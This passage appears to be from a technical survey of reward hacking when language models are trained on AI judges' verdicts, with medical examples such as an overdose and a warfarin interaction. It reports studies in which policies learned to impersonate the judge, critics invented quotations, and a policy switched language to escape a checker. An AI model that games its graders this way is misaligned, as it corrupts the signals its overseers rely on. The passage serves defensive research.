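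The overdose also wins when each criterion gets its own advantage before the weighted sum. A gets +1 for the dose and −1 each for explanation and clarity, while B gets the opposite. Follow-up advice adds nothing because both answers include it. The weighted total is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2 for A and +2 for B.

The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also suggest that a single score need not be the problem. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, the trained policy reached 36.7 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 when the reward was a sum of separate verdicts. A sum has the advantage of giving partial credit. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail requirement, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

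The result therefore depends on what the developer checks before reducing the judgments to a number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate, which sets the reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion. With a gate on the dose, A would score 0.53 and B would score 0. Developers can also train a separate model to measure harm, or penalize a false claim more heavily than silence. All of these safeguards depend on someone or something detecting the false claim. If the judge misses the overdose, B passes the gate and scores 1.0.

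## Independent review of the judge's verdict

A second check on the judge's verdict can stop a false claim from earning a reward only if it catches errors the judge misses. The checker can be the same model working in a different way, a panel of other models, a model that argues against the answer, or a human expert. A second model may add little, because answers that fool one judge tend to fool others.

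### A model that trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a language model learns from its own grading. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and graded them without an answer key. Training then raised the probability of the answers the model had accepted relative to those it had rejected.

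Zhou measured accuracy with a program that checked the policy's final answers against a key. The key never appeared in any prompt and played no part in training. On 1,319 new questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training and 91 percent afterward. Its J fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which means it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

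The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. They were also shorter on average than before, so the policy had not simply learned to write more. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same training method but rewarded right answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's rewards, not the training method, caused the inflation.

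That gap has a simple upper limit. If c is the share of answers that are right, and a and b are again the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)\,a - c\,b \;\le\; 1 - c$$

The judge can overrate the policy only on wrong answers, so the more accurate the policy is, the smaller the possible gap between the judge's score and the policy's true accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. With 20 percent of answers right, the gap could reach 80 points, and it reached 73.5. When the policy could reason before answering, it started with 76 to 88 percent of answers right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

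The judge's scores did not inflate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and the study's only factual test. The policy was already truthful on 89 percent of the questions, and after training the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were truthful. The gap between accepted and truthful answers could not have exceeded 11 points, so the result doesn't show what would happen on questions that the policy usually gets wrong. A weak judge can also produce a small gap. In one mathematics run with reasoning, the gap was 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers after training.

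### Why a panel can share the blind spot

Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges that had taken no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

In the mildest of the three runs, requiring three model families to agree still let through 55 percent of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama accepted on its own. The average across the three runs was 65 percent.

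A short proof explains why combining such verdicts is a weak defense. Suppose that judges without a reference respond only to how plausible an answer looks, and call this plausibility s. Let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s, which never falls as s rises. Even if the judges' remaining errors are independent, a panel of three that must agree unanimously has a false-positive rate of

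$$E\left[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\right] \;\ge\; E[q_1(s)]\;E[q_2(s)]\;E[q_3(s)]$$

where E is the average over wrong answers. The right-hand side is the rate for judges whose errors have nothing in common.

In an invented example, three judges review each answer. Half of the wrong answers look clumsy, and each judge accepts 20 percent of them. The other half look convincing, and each judge accepts 90 percent of them, so each judge accepts 55 percent of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer about 17 percent of the time (0.55³). In this example they do so about 37 percent of the time, the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the rate rises to 73 percent (0.9³).

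The proof also covers majority votes, average scores with a cutoff, and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never change the panel's verdict from accept to reject. Under these rules, making a wrong answer more plausible cannot reduce its chance of passing. If every judge is nearly certain to accept an answer, the panel is also nearly certain to accept it.

The argument assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility, so it does not apply to a judge that looks up a drug label or calculates the dose itself. Zhou's data also suggest that most of the failure came from how readily each judge accepted wrong answers by itself, and less of it from errors the judges shared. With independent errors, the panel would still have accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers after training, instead of 55 percent.

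Using the unanimous panel as the training reward did not change accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer if unsure did not help much either; on a sample of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 percent, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had written its own gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of right answers.

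Zhou also proves a limit for this method. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$a \le 1 - \text{(the judge's own accuracy)}$$

with accuracy measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. The judge solved 93 percent of these problems, which puts the limit at 7 percent. A judge that accepts 71.9 percent cannot have been working independently, whatever its instructions were. Zhou calls this influence of the displayed answer "anchoring".

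The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, ordinary grading inflated the scores in three of five runs, while grading by independent solution inflated them in none of three.

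Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge write more reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write up to 256. A developer would gain either way, but the higher limit makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from independence.

Answering first helps only a judge that can solve the task. When judges chose among 16 programs for each coding problem, the 8-billion-parameter judge overrated its choices by 38 points with ordinary grading and by 23 points when it committed to a solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the overrating from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs an answer that a program can match, such as a maximum daily dose. Zhou leaves open-ended answers, such as a page of advice on managing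 diabetes, to future work.

The method protects less well on yes-or-no questions, such as whether two drugs interact. Two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem seldom match, which helps explain why the false-positive rate was 1.2 percent rather than 7 percent, but two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. If the judge is wrong on 30 percent of the interaction questions that the policy gets wrong, it accepts 30 percent of the policy's wrong answers. Answering first keeps the policy from influencing the judge but doesn't correct the judge's errors, so if both models learned the same misconception, the judge accepts nearly all of the policy's wrong answers.

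### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers tried groups of scorers before language-model judges became common. According to earlier work that Zhou cites, groups of trained reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. As with these groups, the question for panels of language models is how much their members' errors overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli computed the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, averaged these correlations to get ρ, and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

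$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if they always err together. The measured correlation ρ was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. At that ρ, adding judges could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall.

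All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In some of these cases the judges' verdict may be a defensible reading rather than a mistake, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. The figures might differ for questions with a settled factual answer.

Newer models still make overlapping errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, averaged 92 percent accuracy, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, found that errors correlated more within a model family (0.53) than between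 families (0.34). The table compares the panels.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models and 5 small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Effective votes measure how much separate information a panel provides, so a panel with more of them is not necessarily more accurate. By majority vote, the three leading models, worth 1.4 effective votes, were right 93.3 percent of the time, while the mixed panel, worth 3.8, was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 percent against 68.0. The *SynthAVE* panel also beat each of its members, unlike Kohli's. A weak judge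 can add independence by making different mistakes, so developers need to measure a panel's accuracy as well as its diversity.

### Training with two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether two judges give a better training reward than one. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Before this training, the model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. Training with a single judge raised the score to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

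Averaging two judges' ratings did not beat using the better judge alone. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave a score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, and their average gave 0.307. The researchers then discarded the answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale (30 percent of its range). This removed about 5 percent of the answers and raised the score to 0.347.

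Their best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini with both this filter and confidence weighting. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an average rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the two judges' ratings is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 0.5) = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

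The evidence for the filter is mixed. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without it and 0.330 with a cutoff of 30 percent, but 0.301 with a cutoff of 25 percent and 0.273 with 35 percent. Because the benefit disappears with such small changes to the cutoff, it may be partly luck. On science questions, where the researchers trained each policy five times, the improvement over the best single judge (0.412 compared with 0.406) was not statistically significant. The HealthBench scores also do not show whether the policy made fewer false claims.

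Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes one answer denying that warfarin and ibuprofen interact and three that warn about bleeding. One judge rates the denial 1 and the other rates it 5, while both rate each warning 4. Without the filter, the average ratings are 3, 4, 4 and 4, so the denial gets an advantage of −1.73 and training makes it less likely. The filter replaces the disputed rating with the average for the other three answers. All four answers then get a reward of 4 and an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the judge that was right.

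If both judges had rated the denial 5, the filter would have kept it and training would have reinforced it. The filter therefore removes some doubtful rewards but misses errors that both judges make. In medicine, a developer could investigate any answer that either judge rated low, though this would produce more false alarms.

### A second model that argues against the answer

In debate, a critic looks for faults in the policy's answer, and the judge reads the answer and the criticism before deciding. The criticism gives the judge specific claims to check.

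Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the same network, given different instructions, wrote the critiques. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes accepted it, the policy scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each side gained what the other lost.

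The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers.

| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45 percent, of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, while accuracy under the judge alone fell as the reward continued to rise. This stability matters more where no answer key exists, because developers there cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

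Without a critic, the policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 percent of answers by the time training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, it did not do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote long critiques, won almost every debate and caused the policy's accuracy to collapse. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, critics used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, they invented quotations from the answer. Letting the policy reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help with the normal one.

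Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept that the critic may lie. Developers keep only the policy's first answer after training, so they mainly need the critic to improve that answer. This reasoning holds if the judge can recognize a false objection. Otherwise, a critic that invents a study showing no interaction between two drugs could teach the policy to drop a correct warning.

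Debate also learned more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower learning may delay reward hacking, which could explain part of debate's stability. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

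In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They measured how well judges labeled answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, but did not train a policy. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer also argued for it, and no critic replied. They also checked how often judges that reached a correct verdict had verified the answer for themselves.

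| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verified without critic | Verified with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
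| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its false-negative rate barely changed. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it.

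Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the improvement for the first pair halved to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. The result still suggests a quick test before training, in which developers compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's on answers they have already checked. They may not need a long debate either, since a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further replies added nothing measurable.

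Both experiments used tasks whose answers a program could check. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no such answer exists. A critic is also unlikely to object to a false claim, such as one about a drug, if it shares the misconception. When critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were wrong, they mostly approved wrong answers instead of inventing faults in right ones.

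### Choosing cases for human experts

Human experts can correct errors that all the models share, but they cannot read every answer, so developers have to choose which cases to send them. DeepSeekMath needed about 9.2 million scores for one pass over its questions. Sending 1 percent of those to experts would mean about 92,000 reviews.

The simplest rule is to send a person the answers on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and right on 90.9 percent of those, so they all chose the same wrong label on 29. A person who reviewed all 681 disputed pairs would still have missed those 29, about a tenth of the panel's 280 errors.

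Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score that looks beyond the votes. It uses three measurements, each expressed as a percentile between 0 and 1 relative to other cases:

- u is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference between two answers.
- c is high when a judge is unsure, or when its confidence conflicts with what the other judges' responses predict.
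- s is high when verdicts are sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of the answers or rewording the grading instructions.

The score combines them as

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1-u)(1-c)(1-s)\right]^{1/3}$$

If any of the three values is close to 1, the risk is high even when the others are moderate. In one case, all the judges chose the same wrong answer, but the risk score was 0.967 because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

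Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 26.9 percent of the time on average. In the half of cases with the lowest risk scores, they were wrong 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.4 percent for the best simpler method. When a wrong verdict and a right one had exactly the same pattern of votes, the risk score ranked the wrong one as riskier 69 percent of the time. A score based on votes alone can do no better than chance on such pairs.

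An error rate of 14.7 percent among the supposedly safe cases is still high for medical use, and the benchmarks included no clinical task. If every judge firmly holds the same misconception, the score may give no warning, because the panel has a clear preference, each judge fits the pattern and rewording does not change the verdicts. Ba and colleagues caution that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share systematic errors. They also tested the score on fixed answers, but in training a policy might learn to write false answers that judges accept under every wording.

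Experts should also review a random sample of the cases that the judges agree on. If 9 percent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, experts could estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points from a sample of about 350. Detecting rare and dangerous errors requires larger samples, or samples drawn from high-risk subjects such as drug doses.

What experts see before they reach their own answer also matters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after reading the trained policy's arguments, so an expert who starts with the policy's answer and the judge's approval may be too easily convinced. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench avoided this by calculating each score before seeing either answer key.

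### What "independent" has to mean

A reviewer's independence can mean that the answer's wording does not sway it, or that it does not repeat the factual errors of the policy and the judge. Using a model from a different company does not guarantee either kind of independence. If the reviewer writes its own answer before reading the one it is grading, the wording is less likely to sway it. A trusted source, such as a drug reference, can correct a factual error the reviewer would otherwise repeat.

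If the policy, the judge and a second model have all learned the false claim that warfarin and ibuprofen do not interact, the second model will approve the policy's false answer. Making it write its own answer first will not help, because it will repeat the claim. As a critic, it will probably raise no objection. Requiring it to consult a drug reference that lists the bleeding risk gives it a reason to disagree. Fixed rules can provide similar independence. In Ghafouri's tests on clinical records, a rule-based checker added to the panel caught skipped laboratory checks that the models had missed.

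But a source does not help if the judge reads it carelessly. Even with the relevant document, the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested accepted more than a quarter of unsupported claims. A stricter procedure would have the judge write down the key facts from the reference, such as the dose and any dangerous interactions, before it sees the policy's answer. The judge would then compare the answer with those facts one at a time. Zhou's results make this promising for facts with a definite answer, but they come from mathematics. The procedure would also still pass a false claim that the reference contains.

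## Splitting the reward into separately checked parts

A judge can compare an answer with a reference one fact at a time, giving a verdict on each fact instead of one on the whole answer. These smaller verdicts are easier to get right, and they show the developer which part of an answer failed. But training still needs a single score, so the protection depends on how the developer combines the verdicts.

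### Weighted checklists

Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward for an answer from k yes-or-no criteria:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j met and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which describe errors to avoid, have a weight of 0.9. This method is called explicit aggregation. In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria. For 16 answers to a question, explicit aggregation therefore requires about 120 verdicts, while implicit aggregation requires 16.

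In one of the rubrics, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose can still earn about half the points. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Under the weights above, the rubric is worth 5.3 points. The criterion for the safe dose is worth 1.0, and two criteria about the danger of overcorrection are worth 1.6 together. An answer that recommends all 780 units and fails all three can still score up to 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51.

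Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer without help | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
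| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped even when the model that wrote them had no reference answer, and giving it one added another 3.9 points. On a separate set of 20,000 medical questions, implicit aggregation also did better overall than explicit aggregation. The researchers call the fixed weights used in explicit aggregation brittle. But HealthBench scores answers mostly on what they contain, so these gains don't show that the policy made fewer false claims.

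The choice of criteria and weights is another source of error. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. In another comparison, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2 percent. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8 percent, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, although they are the criteria aimed most directly at errors. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric cannot easily foresee a policy's mistakes. For example, a rubric about warfarin and ibuprofen that lists the bleeding risk cannot also list every false statement an answer might add.

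### Checking each claim against evidence

A claim-level checker starts from the answer instead of a list. One model splits the answer into short claims, a search system retrieves evidence, and a checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares four such checkers as training rewards. It also describes EvidenceRL, another 2026 system, which uses a medical claim classifier as a reward in GRPO training.

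In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could search a collection of medical texts before it answered. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted or very short answers, the reward was

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\varphi), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

where r_base mainly measures how closely the answer matches a reference, K is the number of claims, and pₖ is the checker's confidence in its label for claim k. The value of sₖ is 1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. Full support doubles the reward, and full contradiction reduces it to zero.

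Because φ is an average, true claims can still offset a false one. Suppose an answer contains three supported claims and one contradicted claim, each labeled with a confidence of 0.9. Then φ = (2.7 − 1.35) / 4 = 0.34, so the answer's reward is 34 percent higher than if every claim were neutral. The reward is this high even if the contradicted claim recommends a tenfold overdose and the checker has labeled it correctly.

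The average also rewards answers that make few claims. A single supported claim gives φ = 0.9, and adding claims lowers the average unless the checker supports them with equal confidence. When GPT-4o-mini did the checking, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back to 216, but the policy then stopped searching for evidence in 98 percent of cases. A bonus for searching fixed that but cut the length to 141. After the researchers limited the number of searches and checks, the policy began to answer in Chinese, which the English-language checker was not designed for. It stopped when they told it to use English.

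Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, failed in the opposite way. The researchers used it as a checker by comparing the probabilities it gave each label. It labeled 97 to 99 percent of claims neutral, so φ stayed near zero and the checker had almost no influence on training.

| Checker | Claims it labeled supported | Similarity to physicians' answers (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron's probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
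| Small classifier trained on medical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits, Meditron checks | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits and checks | 86.1% | 0.591 |
| (Before training) | | 0.538 |

Meditron failed partly because the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, often only a sentence or two. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share of supported claims from 0 to 35.7 percent. Having GPT-4o-mini split the claims raised it only to 37.5 percent, but having it check them as well raised it to between 65.6 and 77.5 percent.

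Ji and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a standard test doesn't show whether a checker is useful for training, and that developers should look at its verdicts on the policy's own answers. Reward models have a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the reward model that scored highest on the RewardBench benchmark trained the weakest policy.

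The study is weaker evidence that claim checking improves answers. The policy trained with the nearly inactive checker matched the best policy on similarity to physicians' answers. The researchers attribute its improvement to the checking procedure forcing it to format its answers properly. They ran each setting once, and an answer can be similar to a physician's but still be false.

### Claims that lose their meaning

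A checker can be right about every claim it receives and still misjudge an answer if the claims distort what the answer said. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 300 answers that a language model had produced by rewriting doctors' replies on a Reddit forum. The paper compared its own method of splitting answers into claims, also called MedScore, with FActScore, which was developed for biographies, and VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

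| Splitting method | Claims per answer | True according to GPT-4o's memory | True according to retrieved medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 81.9% | 65.2% |

The answers were the same each time, but their apparent accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percent. When two annotators examined the claims from three answers, they found only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid. Many of the others had lost a condition. One answer said doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare, and FActScore extracted the claim "The tests are rare." A similar error could turn "take ibuprofen unless you are on warfarin" into "take ibuprofen". Three answers are too few for a reliable error rate, but the large differences in the table don't depend on them.

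A policy could also exploit these errors. Huang and colleagues found that the checker tended to accept overly general claims because many documents seemed to support them. Repeated claims also count more than once, so a policy could raise its average by restating an easy fact. Extracting fewer claims can leave nothing to check, which happened with VeriScore in 44 of the 300 answers.

Claim checking cannot detect omissions, however well it splits the text. An answer that describes ibuprofen accurately but never mentions the risk of bleeding would pass every check. A rubric with a criterion for that risk would catch the omission. A claim checker is better able to catch false statements that the rubric's author did not foresee.

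### A critic that chooses what to check

Checking every claim also takes a lot of work. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims. If each of the 9.2 million samples in one pass of *DeepSeekMath*'s training contained that many, there would be about 276 million claims to check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of checks by training a critic to pick out the claims most likely to be false.

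The critic picks a claim from the answer, and an outside checker looks it up in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. The checker also confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic cannot win by inventing an error. The critic only chooses which claim to check, and the reward depends on the evidence, whereas a judge in a debate might believe a persuasive but false objection.

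The method aims for answers that pass every possible check. If R(a, c) is 1 when answer a passes check c and 0 when it fails, the goal is to maximize

$$\min_{c} R(a,c)$$

which is 1 only if nothing fails. The critic approximates this minimum by searching for the worst claim. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims and one is false. If the reward is the share of true claims, the false one costs only 1/30, or 0.03. If instead a critic finds the false claim half the time and the checker rejects it 90 percent of the time, it costs 0.45 on average. Even a mediocre critic can therefore penalize one false claim much more heavily than an average does.

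Wu and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of medical conditions, using 120 conditions for training and 50 for testing. The policy was Qwen3-4B. The critic started from the same model and proposed four claims per answer.

| Training | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 3.38 | |
| General reward model | 35.1 | 2.36 | |
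| Checker tests every claim | 34.2 | 1.99 | 524,329 |
| Checker tests the critic's choices | 35.2 | 1.67 | 76,800 |

The critic halved the number of false claims without making answers less informative, and it needed about a seventh of the checks. With the same model on biographies, three repeated runs averaged 83.1 percent true claims, compared with 79.3 percent when the checker tested every claim. However, the checking method used in training also graded the finished policies, so a false claim that passed the check would earn a reward and then count as true in the results.

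The method depends on that checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims in biographies was 60.7 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9 percent. The critic also has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, the policy scored about the same as with a learning one (82.5 versus 81.7 percent), but partly because it made fewer claims. Its biographies averaged 17.8 true claims instead of 21.6, and 3.8 false ones instead of 4.8. Wu and colleagues regard this score as inflated, though a developer of a medical system might accept fewer true statements in exchange for fewer false ones.

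A shared misconception could still get through. If the critic also rates the claim that warfarin and ibuprofen do not interact as true, it will probably name some other claim, and the checker will never look up the false one. Checking only the claims the critic names takes less work than checking every claim, but it risks leaving the most dangerous ones untested.

### Separate models for benefit and harm

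Another approach gives harm its own score. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Training then seeks the highest average reward that keeps the average cost below a chosen limit. In practice, the policy learns from the score

$$r - \lambda c$$

where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is a weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The developer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and the algorithm works out the weight.

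In the dose example, the weighted sum gave 0.53 to A, which has the right dose, and 0.67 to B, which recommends ten times as much. If the cost model gives A a cost of 0 and B a cost of 1, A wins once λ exceeds 10/15 − 8/15, or about 0.13. If the reward model misses the overdose and scores B at 1.0, λ has to exceed 0.47. The cost model can therefore correct the reward model's mistake, but only if it detects the overdose itself. A limit on average cost also permits rare but serious errors. If the limit is 0.01, a policy can recommend the overdose in one of every 100 answers, as long as the other 99 are harmless.

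Rule-Based Rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, breaks safe behavior into simple statements that a language model checks separately, such as whether a refusal lectures the user. Later systems score several qualities at once, and their developers must still decide how much each should count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate answers to about 70,000 prompts on ten safety rules. They then measured each rule's entropy, H, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale and low when most answers get the same rating. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. *ENCORE* therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

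$$e^{-H_k/2}$$

The researchers report that this beats equal weights on a benchmark's safety tasks. But predicting people's preferences is not the same as detecting false claims. Also, a rule that gives every answer the same rating has the lowest possible entropy but provides no information. The formula also keeps the weights fairly close together. With ten rules and a five-point scale, even a rule with zero entropy could get at most about 20 percent of the total weight, which is too little for a rule about dangerous doses to outweigh the other nine.

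Separate scores give little protection if the developer adds them up again, because a strong score for one quality can again hide a failure in another. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, describe a company's medical reward model that scores each quality separately, but they add the scores together during training. They report a HealthBench score of 62.7 for the resulting policy.

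### A gate on the dose

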